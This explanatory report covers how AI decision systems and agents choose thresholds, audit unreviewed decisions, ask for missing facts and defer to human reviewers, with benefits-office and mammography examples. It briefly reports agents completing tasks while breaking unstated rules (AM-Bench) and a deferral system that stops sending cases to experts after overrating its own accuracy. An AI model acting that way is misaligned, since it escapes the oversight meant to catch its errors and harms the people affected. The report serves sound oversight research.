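READY reports how much lower reviewer accuracy could be than assumed before an agent fails. With its chosen threshold, Sonnet 5 still qualifies if reviewers are right only 68 percent of the time. The minimum is 80.5 percent for GPT-5.4 and 89 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna, which leaves almost no room for error with Luna. When the team assumed 80 percent accuracy and chose new thresholds, the average share of cases sent to review rose from 53 to 76 percent.

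Reviewers may well do worse than 90 percent on the hard cases sent to them. When clinicians checked a sample of the answers in CliniCARE-Bench's key that were decided by a split vote, they agreed with only 75 percent. Some of those answers may be wrong, and an agent might not escalate the same cases, but the figure is low enough that a hospital should measure its own reviewers' accuracy on escalated cases before relying on the result for GPT-5.4.

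The test also covers only 25 audit questions, and a random split leaves nearly every question with patients in both halves. The results therefore support using the agents on more patients with the same questions, but are much weaker evidence about how the agents would perform on a new question.

### Conformal risk control

An office can choose its threshold using a rule that comes with a guarantee, instead of picking one and then testing it. Conformal prediction sets ranges that contain the true value a chosen share of the time. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends this method to other kinds of error.

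Suppose the benefits office has 999 old claims and wants at most 2 percent of all claims to end in a wrong decision that nobody reviewed. For each threshold, it counts the unreviewed errors among the old claims. It then adds one, as if the next claim were certain to be an error, and divides by 1,000.

| Threshold | Unreviewed errors in 999 claims | With one added | Share of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
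| 0.80 | 31 | 32 | 3.2% |
| 0.85 | 24 | 25 | 2.5% |
| 0.90 | 19 | 20 | 2.0% |
| 0.95 | 8 | 9 | 0.9% |

The office uses the lowest threshold that meets the limit, which is 0.90. In general, for n old cases and a limit α, the rule is to take the lowest threshold at which

(unreviewed errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

To see why this works, suppose the office also knew the right outcome of the next claim. It could then choose the lowest threshold that left at most 20 unreviewed errors among all 1,000 claims. Assuming the worst about the next claim gives the same threshold or a higher one, which never leaves more unreviewed errors. If the next claim is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, its chance of being an unreviewed error is at most 2 percent.

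The added error is a worst-case assumption, which can be too cautious because the harm a new case can cause at a strict setting may be much smaller than the maximum. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) shows how to improve on this assumption.

The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee is an average over the old cases as well as the new one, so an office with an unlucky set of old claims can get a threshold that is too low. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of polyps in the gut, with a 10 percent limit on the share of polyp pixels that the program missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the images, the program missed 9.87 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so many splits must have gone over the limit.

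Guaranteeing an average also requires fewer past cases. For a limit of 1 percent, an average guarantee requires at least 99 old claims with no unreviewed errors, while a 95 percent confidence bound requires 299 unreviewed decisions.

The method also limits unreviewed errors as a share of all claims, which differs from selective risk, the share of the system's own decisions that are wrong. At 40 percent coverage, unreviewed errors in 2 percent of all claims mean a selective risk of 5 percent. The office cannot simply use selective risk in the rule instead, because the proof requires an error measure that never rises when the threshold does. Selective risk can rise, as it did from 20 to 33 percent in the altered table of ten claims. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that with such measures, the error can exceed the rule's limit by almost any amount.

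*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) offers a version that covers selective risk, the error rate among accepted cases. Each case gets a penalty of 1 if the system accepts a wrong answer, 0 if it accepts a right one, and α, the error limit, if it sends the case to review. The average penalty is at most α exactly when the selective risk is at most α. If the limit is 5 percent and the system accepts 60 of 100 claims, 3 of them with wrong answers, the total penalty is 3 + 40 × 0.05 = 5. The average penalty is then 0.05, and the error rate among accepted claims is 3 in 60, also 5 percent.

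The guarantee then depends on how much the results change when the office adds or removes one old case. If the scores rank cases well, the chosen threshold hardly changes. Angelopoulos estimates the effect by drawing many random samples from the old cases, and lowers the error limit by that amount. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the correction was 0.006, and it raised accuracy on accepted photographs from just under the 90 percent target to just over it. The theorem assumes that the true size of the correction is known, though, and he leaves open whether the estimate has a guarantee of its own.

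### Learn then Test

An office that wants assurance about the particular threshold it will use needs a stronger promise than an average. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat every possible threshold as a claim that the data must prove. The office works through these steps:

1. It sets a limit on selective risk, say 5 percent, and an acceptable chance of being misled, say 5 percent as well.
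2. It lists the thresholds it would consider, from strictest to loosest, before it looks at the test cases.
3. For the strictest threshold, it assumes that the true error rate is exactly 5 percent and calculates the chance of seeing as few errors as it did. This chance is the p-value.
4. If the p-value is at most 0.05, the threshold passes and the office moves on to the next one.
5. It stops at the first failure and uses the last threshold that passed.

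Suppose a test on old claims gives these results.

| Threshold | Unreviewed decisions | Errors | Observed error rate | P-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 200 | 3 | 1.5% | 0.009 | pass |
| 0.95 | 400 | 11 | 2.8% | 0.019 | pass |
| 0.90 | 600 | 20 | 3.3% | 0.032 | pass |
| 0.85 | 700 | 30 | 4.3% | 0.22 | fail |

The office uses 0.90. The observed error rate at 0.85 was also under 5 percent, but a system with a true error rate of 5 percent would produce a result that low about one time in five.

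With at least 95 percent probability, every threshold that passed meets the limit. This holds even when the office tests several thresholds, because it tests them in a fixed order. It can pass a threshold that breaks the limit only if it passes the earliest such threshold on its list, and the chance of that is at most 5 percent.

If the office tested the thresholds in no particular order, it would have to divide the 5 percent among them. Each of the four would need a p-value of 0.0125 or less, and only the 0.98 threshold would pass. The system would then decide 200 claims by itself instead of 600.

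Testing the strictest threshold first can also leave the office with no approved threshold. If a threshold of 0.99 let through only 20 claims, it could not pass even with no errors, and the office would have to stop there. For a 5 percent limit, the list should start at a threshold that lets through at least 59 claims. In their own ImageNet experiment, which had a 15 percent limit, Angelopoulos and colleagues left out thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 photographs.

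Unlike READY, this method lets the office choose and test a threshold on the same cases, so it doesn't have to set aside half of them. But the method tends to be cautious. On the 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Angelopoulos found that it accepted fewer than either version of conformal risk control and that its thresholds varied more from sample to sample. The caution seems worthwhile for a benefits office that will use one threshold for thousands of families. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) also suggests that a limit that holds with high probability may be more relevant in practice than one that holds on average.

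Both methods work no matter how bad the model is, a point the tutorial *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) makes about Learn then Test. With a bad model, no useful threshold passes, and the office has to review nearly everything.

### When future claims differ from past ones

All these guarantees assume that new claims come from the same distribution as the old ones. In the earlier example, the system made 6 unreviewed errors on 900 salaried workers' claims and 12 on 100 casual workers' claims, so 1.8 percent of all claims ended in an unreviewed error. If casual workers grew from 10 to 30 percent of claimants, 4.1 percent of claims would end in an unreviewed error and selective risk would rise from 2.9 to 7.7 percent, even with the same model and threshold.

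An office that knows about such a change can correct for it. Angelopoulos and colleagues weight each old case by how common such cases are now divided by how common they were before. Each old claim from a casual worker would count three times, and each old claim from a salaried worker about 0.78 times. This works only if, within each kind of file, each answer is right as often as before. A new income limit would break that condition, and no weighting of claims decided under the old limit would fix the problem.

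They also give a general bound on how much the error rate can rise after changes that nobody can describe in advance. The bound adds up the differences between each old case's distribution and the new one's, so if 1,000 old cases each differ by just 0.1 percentage points, it allows an error rate of 100 percent. An office therefore can't rely on this bound and has to keep checking the system in use.

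### Decisions whose outcome nobody sees

Once the system is running, the office learns the right answer mainly for claims it sends to reviewers, because nobody rechecks the others unless something prompts them to. Appeals reveal some wrong refusals, but only some people appeal. If the system wrongly refuses 50 of 1,000 claimants and 10 of them appeal, counting appeals gives an error rate of 1 percent when the real one is 5 percent. Wrong payments are even harder to detect, since the people who receive them have little reason to complain.

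*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that learns its threshold while in use, from experts' answers to the cases it passes on. If the system overestimates its accuracy at some confidence level, it stops sending those cases to experts and never receives the answers that would correct it. Suppose it is right 70 percent of the time at a certain level. Experts will still confirm its first three answers there about a third of the time. If the system used the average of those results as its estimate, it would then rate itself 100 percent accurate at that level and accept all its later answers there without review.

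To avoid relying on too few answers, the method acts on a lower confidence bound. In a run of 50,000 questions, three right answers out of three give a lower bound of about 1 percent, so the system keeps asking the experts. After 300 right answers out of 300, the bound is about 96 percent. The method also accounts for the length of the experts' queue before sending them another case.

The method assumes that experts are always right and that accuracy at each confidence level never changes. Once it has accepted a level, it gets few or no new expert answers at that level, so it could easily miss a later decline in accuracy. It is a good way to learn an initial threshold, but a benefits office also needs to notice when that threshold is no longer right.

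### Random audits

The most direct check is to pick unreviewed decisions at random and find out whether they were right. If officers instead pick claims that look odd, they will miss the confident errors that look normal. Auditors should decide each claim before they see the system's answer. They also need to get any missing facts, such as by calling the employer, or they may make the same guess as the system.

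Suppose the system decides 30,000 claims a year without review, with an error rate of 1 percent. The office audits 50 of them a month, or 150 a quarter, and expects to find one or two errors each quarter. It investigates if it finds five or more, which would happen in about 2 percent of quarters even if the error rate stayed at 1 percent. If the error rate rises to 3 percent, the audit has only a 47 percent chance of triggering an investigation in the first quarter. During that quarter the system makes about 150 extra errors. At €200 each, they cost €30,000, while the audits cost €1,500 at €10 each. The office should audit far more claims.

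The office can also audit a larger share of some decisions than others. If it checks 10 percent of refusals and 1 percent of payments, each wrong refusal it finds represents about 10, and each wrong payment about 100. The office learns more about wrong refusals, which are the more serious error, and can still estimate the overall error rate if it picks claims at random within each group.

### Signs of drift

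The office can spot some changes before audit results arrive by tracking the share of claims above the threshold, the share with a missing payslip, the mix of claimants and how often reviewers overrule the system. If coverage jumps from 62 to 75 percent in a week, something has changed, perhaps a new form or a new version of the model. The office should immediately audit more claims and may want to raise the threshold until it knows the cause.

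Steady figures are much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because a model's error rate can double while its confidence hardly changes, as happened with Claude Fable 5 in Sánchez's test. The office should therefore also watch for changes outside the system, such as new rules or new payroll software at a large employer, and treat each as a reason to check.

### People who learn the threshold

A threshold can also change what people submit. If claims with a complete form go through at once and claims with a blank field wait three weeks, claimants and their advisers will learn to fill in every field, guessing if necessary. Officers who enter data may do the same to keep the queue short. The files then look more complete than before, but the information in them is less reliable. People who want to cheat can submit slightly different versions of a claim until one passes.

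Suppliers can have a similar incentive. A company paid for each claim decided without review earns more if its model's confidence scores are higher, whether or not the model is more accurate.

Keeping the threshold secret helps only for a while, because anyone who submits many claims can work out roughly where it lies. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to argue that the threshold is wrong. Random audits stay effective longer because nobody can predict which claims the office will check. The office can publish the threshold and the audit results and keep secret only which claims it will audit.

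### When to test again

READY does not cover how to design monitoring, but Chatrath and colleagues do set out which changes invalidate a test. Their rules apply to the benefits office as follows.

| What changes | What the office does |
|---|---|
| The target, the cost of a review or the assumed accuracy of reviewers | Recalculates the threshold from stored results |
| The definition of a right decision | Scores the stored results again, if they contain everything the new definition needs |
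| The model, its instructions, its tools or the records it can search | Runs the system again on the test claims |
| The kinds of claim it receives | Collects new claims that represent them, then runs the system again |

Recalculating the threshold under the first rule is sound when reviews have become more expensive, but not when a system has failed and someone keeps assuming better reviewers until it passes, because the held-out results have then influenced the threshold.

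The third rule covers changes that may look too small to matter. For example, a supplier may replace the model behind an online service without changing the service's name. The office should require a fixed version in its contract, or at least notice of each change, and keep the old version running until the new one has passed testing.

Every new test needs claims that nobody has used to choose a threshold, so the office has to keep collecting them. It can use audited claims above the threshold and reviewed claims below it. A second officer should check the reviewed claims first, because a reviewer's mistake would otherwise count as the correct answer in the next test.

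## Collect missing information before deciding

A claim may score below the threshold only because a payslip is missing. Requesting the payslip by letter costs less than a review and may make the review unnecessary.

A question is worth asking if the better decision it allows is worth more than the question costs, including any delay. Decision theorists call this gain the value of information. Suppose a claimant without a payslip has a 0.80 chance of being eligible. At the costs used earlier, paying her now costs €40 on average, refusing her costs €800, and a faultless review costs €10. A request for the payslip costs €4. If she sends it, it settles the case, and if she doesn't, the claim goes to a reviewer. When a share r of such claimants reply, the request costs on average

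4 + 10(1 − r).

If half the claimants reply, asking first costs an average of €9 per claim, €1 less than sending every claim straight to review. The two options cost the same at a reply rate of 40 percent, which is the cost of the request divided by the cost of the review. Delay raises this break-even rate to 70 percent if waiting for the post costs the claimant €3 more than waiting for a reviewer. If the difference is more than €6, asking first costs more than review even if everyone replies.

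The payslip's value also depends on what the office would do without it. An office with no reviewers would pay this claim, so a payslip that settles it is worth €40. With reviewers, the payslip is worth only €10, because a €10 review would also settle the claim.

Silence can be informative too. Of 100 such claimants, 80 are eligible. If 45 of those 80 reply but only 5 of the other 20 do, the 50 who don't reply include 35 eligible people and 15 ineligible ones. Their chance of eligibility is 0.70 rather than 0.80, so paying one of them without a review costs an average of €60 instead of €40, but refusing one costs an average of €700. Treating silence as an admission, as Robodebt did, would be wrong for most of these people.

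In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) propose that a language-model agent decide whether to ask a question by weighing the expected gain from asking against the effort required of the user, instead of using a fixed confidence threshold. Someone still has to decide how much the user's effort is worth, but the agent can then guess in a casual game and ask before a medical diagnosis, even at the same level of confidence.

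### Which fact to ask for

Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, put a number on individual facts. Agents in their test make plans, such as delivery routes or staff rotas, while another person holds facts that are absent from the records. A plan's loss is 0 if it is the best possible and 1 if nobody could carry it out. For each missing fact, a program calculates

regret = min over all plans of max(loss if the fact holds, loss if it does not).

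The regret is the loss that even the safest plan risks while the fact is unknown. It is zero when the same plan is best whatever the fact turns out to be, as in a determinable case. So a fact can affect the outcome a lot and still not be worth asking about. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup cuts the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best recipe stays the same, so the regret is zero. The price of maltose changes the best recipe, and its regret is 0.093.

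The value of a fact also depends on which other facts are known. In a task about shared rides, the regret from not having a 25-minute limit on each ride was zero for an agent that had only the records, but 0.141 for an agent that had all the other missing facts. A program that values each question separately could therefore fail to ask about the limit. Regret also doesn't account for how likely a fact is, so an office with good probability estimates should compare expected losses instead.

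Another approach is to choose the question that most reduces uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) applies this to uncertainty about the user's goal, and adds the condition that the question should also improve the agent's later actions. Without that condition, an agent might ask a claimant which of eight banks she uses instead of whether she has a second job. The bank question removes more uncertainty, but only a second job could change the decision.

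Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025) argue in *To Ask or Not to Ask* that when only an expert knows the missing fact, a system should ask for it instead of handing over the whole decision. In their example, there are four possible answers, and the right one depends on two yes-or-no facts. The model knows one fact and the expert knows the other, so each can only narrow the answer to two and is right half the time. Any rule that uses the model's fact to choose which of them decides is also right half the time. If the model gets the expert's fact, it is always right.

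They also prove that when the expert has time for only a few cases, the best ones to ask about are those where the expert's input would reduce the expected error most. These are not always the cases with the lowest confidence. If a phone call would cut the chance of error from 45 to 44 percent on one claim and from 20 to 1 percent on another, the officer should call about the second claim.

### Whether language models notice and ask

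When *MediQ* (2024) gave early models part of a patient's record, they always answered without requesting more evidence unless their instructions offered the option to ask.

Models had trouble choosing the right question even when they only had to pick it from a list. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tested them on problems that each lacked exactly one fact. The best models of the time chose correctly in more than 90 percent of school maths problems but in no more than half of the logic and planning problems. Their scores were almost the same on just the logic problems they could solve when given all the facts, so being able to solve a problem did not ensure that a model could identify the missing fact.

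Agents have to notice missing information while they are working on a task. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 300 database and programming tasks, each containing three to five planted gaps, ambiguities or contradictions. The agents could question a simulated colleague, who answered only if the question targeted one of these planted problems. The table shows the database results, counting a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

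| Model | Solved with all facts given | Solved when the agent had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |

No model solved more than 9.4 percent of the programming tasks when it had to ask for missing information. Success falls so far because the agent must close every gap to solve a task. An agent with an independent 61 percent chance of finding each of four gaps finds all four only 14 percent of the time.

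Asking about everything is not a solution, because people have to answer the questions. Trinh and colleagues score an agent on the harmonic mean of the last two columns, which is low if either is low. An agent that finds four of five gaps but asks 50 questions, only four of them relevant, scores 14.5 percent. They also trained a smaller model with a reward of 0.3 for each relevant question, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a further reward for the share of gaps it found. The trained model asked better questions and solved more tasks, and training on database tasks also helped it with programming tasks.

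A missing rule is harder to notice than a missing goal, because the work can continue without it. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four kinds of agent software, for a total of 20,160 runs. The agents finished 13.8 percent of the tasks when the instructions left out the goal and 77.5 percent when they left out the rules. The second figure is about the same as with full instructions, but every one of those finished runs broke a rule. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the agents' questions would have raised the success rate from 12.5 to 36.6 percent when the goal was missing, but only from 0 to 3.2 percent when the rules were missing.

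A score of zero is harsh, since nobody had told the agents the rules they broke. But an office creates the same situation when it tells an agent to clear a backlog and forgets to mention that no payment may be stopped without a letter. The office would see finished work and get few questions from the agent.

Newer models still ask poor questions. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) had simulated users give 74 web tasks in their own words to nine models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The models asked 609 questions in 3,330 runs, and only 24 percent were about a requirement the user had left out. Forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting didn't help; the share of requirements it met went from 43.4 to 42.1 percent. Better questions could have recovered only part of the performance lost when users' wording replaced the original instructions. In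 60 percent of the runs that did worse, the agent had acted on what the user said and still got something wrong.

Tang and colleagues' planning test from November 2026 gives a clearer measure because it pairs each fact that changes the plan with a similar-sounding one that doesn't. Three of the four models asked questions regularly. They uncovered 39 to 52 percent of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41 percent of those that didn't, so they did only slightly better than agents that ask without regard to the plan. GPT-6.1 Sol's first plan was impossible to carry out in 58 percent of tasks, although its average loss was only 0.03 when it had all the facts. It asked roughly 11 questions on each of the larger tasks but learned only 37 percent of the facts that mattered.

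The test is stricter than office work because the person with the facts may answer only questions about a specific object. Asking "Are there any other constraints?" yields no information, whereas a helpful colleague would list them.

### What happens to the answer

Real people can also be less helpful than simulated ones. When 19 volunteers played the person with the facts in Tang and colleagues' study, 43 percent of their replies to a wrong plan left out the fact that would have corrected it. A language model in the same role left it out of 7 percent of its replies. An office that tests its system on simulated claimants may therefore overestimate how much it will learn from a single letter.

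A model can perform worse when it receives a fact partway through a conversation than when it has the fact from the start, even if the answer it receives is complete. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces and revealed one piece per turn. Both models it tested became much less reliable, even with only two pieces. When a payslip arrives, the office can avoid this problem by adding it to the file and starting a new run with everything included.

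More information can also make a model more likely to decide without making its decisions more accurate. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* compared letting Qwen 3.8 27B choose one more fact about an invented patient with giving it a random one. The model made a diagnosis 68 percent of the time after a fact it chose and 57 percent after a random fact, but those diagnoses were right 65 and 67 percent of the time, respectively. With 105 pairs, neither difference is certain. The model also asked for more information in half the cases where it already had all the evidence. An office should test its threshold separately on claims where a reply has come in, because a higher score after the reply may not mean a better decision.

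### Errors over many steps

An agent that handles a claim from start to finish might take twenty steps, such as finding the records, reading the payslip, calculating the allowance and writing to the landlord. If each step is 98 percent reliable and errors are independent, all twenty steps succeed in about 67 percent of runs (0.98^20). Every step could pass a threshold of 0.95 while about a third of runs contain an error. For 95 percent of runs to be free of errors, each step would have to be about 99.7 percent reliable.

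Real errors are rarely independent. An agent that reads the wrong month in step 2 will probably get the later steps wrong too. For the same average reliability, clustered errors leave more runs entirely correct but make the bad runs worse. Agents also sometimes notice and fix their own mistakes.

A check at the end comes too late if one of the steps is irreversible. Suppose step 8 deletes old records. There is a 15 percent chance that something has gone wrong in steps 1 to 8, and a reviewer who finds the error after step 20 can't restore the records. A reviewer who checks just before the deletion can still stop it.

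Questions lose value for the same reason. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, give an upper limit on what an answer is worth after t steps:

value at t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C),

where C is the share of the steps so far that depended on the missing fact. If six of the first ten steps used the wrong month, correcting it is worth at most 40 percent of what it would have been worth at the start.

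They tested this by removing a fact from an agent's instructions and supplying it later. These are the success rates on one set of tool-use tasks, again counting the best of three attempts.

| When the agent got the fact | Goal missing | Input data missing |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the run | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
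| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

The averages come from small groups, so differences of a few points mean little, but the early drop for missing goals is large. In the paper's programming tasks, supplying a missing rule after 90 percent of the run still gave a success rate of 68 percent, compared with 56 percent without it. The summary's conclusion that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none is therefore too strong.

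The three agents, all now old models, asked late or not at all when left to decide for themselves. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of sessions, and its first question came 43 percent of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 percent of sessions, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

An agent cannot ask about everything before it starts, because many gaps appear only during the work. In HiL-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61 percent of the gaps in database tasks when it could explore the database, but 11 percent from the task description alone. An agent should therefore ask about the goal and the firm rules before it begins, and about each input when it reaches the first step that needs that input. It can carry on with other steps while it waits for answers.

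An agent can also reconsider after every step whether to continue. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a weaker model updates its estimate of whether it will succeed as it works, and hands the task to a stronger model when doing so has a higher expected value. The method depends on well-calibrated estimates, and the paper leaves open whether current models' signals are good enough.

### Checkpoints and safe defaults

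A checkpoint is a step that the agent may not take until someone approves it. Whether to make a step a checkpoint should depend on the agent's confidence, how hard the step is to undo, and how many people it affects. If an error costs €200 per claim, a change the agent is 99 percent sure of has an expected cost of €2 if it affects one claim, but €8,000 if it affects 4,000.

| | Reaches one claim | Reaches many claims |
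|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Draft a letter: go ahead and log it | Re-sort the queue: go ahead, then check a sample |
| Hard to undo | Tell a landlord that payments have stopped: get approval first | Delete old records: get approval, then start with a small batch |

The software around the agent should enforce these stops, because an agent that has misread its task may not detect that it has reached one.

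An agent that stops for approval only before irreversible actions may not have to stop often. This matters because people who approve too many requests stop reading them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. About 80 percent of the actions came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions, and 73 percent appeared to have a person in the loop. Anthropic's model Claude classified each action without seeing the whole task, and it tended to find human involvement where there was none. People had some involvement in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67 percent on complex ones.

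The study also found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent of stops), and less often to clarify a vague request (13 percent) or seek approval before an action (11 percent). Anthropic suggests that the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that it may stop at the wrong moments. The evidence for that sense is thin, because a hard task contains more to ask about.

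Every checkpoint needs a default for when nobody answers in time. The default should be the response that does the least harm if it is wrong, which isn't always doing nothing. For the claimant with a 0.80 chance of eligibility, refusing the claim if there is no reply within 14 days would be convenient for the office but would cost twenty times as much on average as paying provisionally. A family already receiving the allowance should keep it while a question about their file is open.

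If the default is to go ahead without a reply, an action can also escape human review. For example, if an agent may delete records when nobody objects within an hour, a request sent at eleven at night may go through before anyone reads it. For deletions, the default should be to keep the records until someone approves, however long that takes.

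## Choose which cases go to a person

Some cases will still score below the confidence threshold after a system has collected the facts it can get. Passing one of them to a person helps only if the person is more likely than the system to be right about it, and a low machine score doesn't show that.

| | Chance machine is right | Chance radiologist is right | Who decides at a threshold of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
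| Blurred scan | 0.70 | 0.60 | radiologist |
| Unusual but clear scan | 0.92 | 0.99 | machine |

The blur lowers the machine's confidence, but it hampers the radiologist even more. The unusual scan shows a rare condition that the radiologist recognises at once. With 100 scans of each kind, the threshold produces 60 + 92, or 152 right answers. The radiologist alone would get 159 right and the machine alone 162, so the threshold does worse than either of them. Swapping the two assignments gives 169. (If the hospital can repeat the blurred scan, that is better still.)

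Reviews also cost money. If an error costs E, a review costs R, the machine is right with probability c and the person with probability h, acting costs E(1 − c) on average and escalating costs R + E(1 − h). Escalation is cheaper when

h − c > R/E.

where R is the cost of a review and E the cost of an error. With errors at €200 and reviews at €10, the person has to be more than 5 percentage points better than the machine. The unusual scan qualifies and the blurred one does not. Unlike a fixed reviewer error rate, h can differ from case to case.

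### Learning to defer

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced the term "learning to defer" for training a model to account for the strengths and weaknesses of the person it defers to. In the paper's example, a model that is often wrong about melanomas without pigment passes them to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should decide those cases itself, even when it is uncertain. If the doctor knows some other illness well, the model should pass on more of those cases than its own uncertainty would suggest.

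Their method minimises the losses of the whole arrangement:

total loss = sum over cases of [(1 − s) × model's loss + s × person's loss],

where s is 1 if the model passes the case on and 0 if it decides. Older methods put a fixed penalty in place of the person's loss. Madras and colleagues prove that the two approaches can be made equivalent when the person does equally well on every case. They add that if a doctor is biased against some group, a less biased model should defer less often for that group. Their experiments simulated the human decision-makers, so they show that the method can adapt to such flaws but not how common the flaws are.

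Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, work out the rule for the case where only the number of errors matters. The system should defer when the person's chance of being right is at least as high as the probability of the model's best answer. To teach a model this rule, they add "defer" to its list of possible answers. In training, the model gets credit for the right answer and also for "defer" whenever the person got that case right. With ideal training, its outputs become

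answer's share = answer's probability / (1 + h), and "defer" share = h / (1 + h).

For the unusual scan, the best answer gets a share of 0.92/1.99, or 0.46, and "defer" gets 0.50, so the radiologist decides. For the blurred scan, the best answer gets 0.44 and "defer" gets 0.38, so the machine decides.

A designer could instead estimate c and h with two separate programs and compare them. Mozannar and Sontag agree that this gives the same rule in principle, but show that it can fail when the model is too simple to learn everything. Suppose officers are always right about 600 salaried workers' claims, and a simple model trained on every kind of claim is right about 80 percent of 400 casual workers' claims. If officers take the salaried claims and the model takes the rest, 920 of the 1,000 decisions are right. A model that ignores salaried claims might get 95 percent of the casual workers' claims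 right, which raises the total to 980. A buyer who can't retrain the model has to use separate estimates.

### The record of human decisions

Learning to defer requires past cases that include both the right answer and a person's decision. A benefits office has thousands of decisions by its officers, but often no other record of the right answer. If it treats those decisions as correct, the officers appear to be right every time and the system learns to defer too often. A hospital can check diagnoses independently against biopsies, but the office would have to reinvestigate a sample of claims.

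The sample should also be drawn at random from all claims, and officers should decide those claims without seeing the machine's answer, as in an audit. If officers have only seen claims that an older system escalated, their record is little evidence of how well they would decide the rest.

Small samples make it hard to tell whether officers are more accurate than the machine. If officers were right on 95 of 100 unusual claims, their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 89 to 98 percent, so the office could not yet tell whether they do better than a machine that is right on 92 percent. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, because people tend to err in similar ways. That gives more data but hides differences between officers.

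### The false alarm of 1983

In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who had to judge whether the attack was real, decided it probably was not. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Justifying Human Involvement in the AI Decision-Making Loop* says one of his reasons was the small number of missiles. The system had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for launches.

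Petrov could see no more of the sky than the system could, but he could ask whether a country starting a nuclear war would begin with only five missiles. Suppose 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with so few missiles, while half of all false alarms would show so few. Seeing only five then divides the odds of a real attack by 50. A confidence score based only on the light from a possible launch omits this evidence, even if it is well calibrated.

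The Petrov case is weaker evidence about human judgement in general. MIT Sloan Management Review warns against drawing conclusions from a single incident, since nobody hears about the times a warning system correctly stayed silent. It also says that Petrov did not want to be the one to complete the destruction of the planet, even if the attack was real. He might therefore have made the same decision if it had been. The case does support having a person check every such alarm, whatever the machine's confidence, because alarms are rare and a mistaken launch is irreversible.

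### CoDoC and the limits of a score

Google's CoDoC adds deferral to a medical AI system without changing the system itself. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) explain in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* that CoDoC learns from three things about each past case: the AI's score from 0 (certainly no disease) to 1 (certainly disease), the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. A few hundred cases are typically enough. CoDoC learns the scores at which the AI is more accurate than clinicians. It accepts the AI's verdict when the score is very low or very high, and defers to a clinician when the score is in between.

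In a simulation on old British mammograms, CoDoC cut false positives by 25 percent compared with common clinical practice, without missing more cancers. Simulations also showed that clinicians could read two-thirds fewer cases. All the tests used past records, so they could not show how clinicians would behave if the system chose their cases.

CoDoC doesn't use the images, which makes it easy to add to a system but also limits it. If a blurred scan and a clear one get the same score, CoDoC treats them alike, even though a radiologist may read the clear one much more accurately.

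### One radiologist or two

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether an AI risk score could identify which mammograms need a second reader. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women, screened between April 2021 and December 2022, to AI-supported screening or the usual double reading. In the AI-supported group, the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each score. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

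*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, supports this design with earlier studies of the same software, in which 87 to 90 percent of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. It also cites an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one for about every 2,300 second readings. If the top tenth contains the same share of those extra cancers, second readings there would find one in about 260.

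*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the latest results, on cancers that screening missed.

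| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
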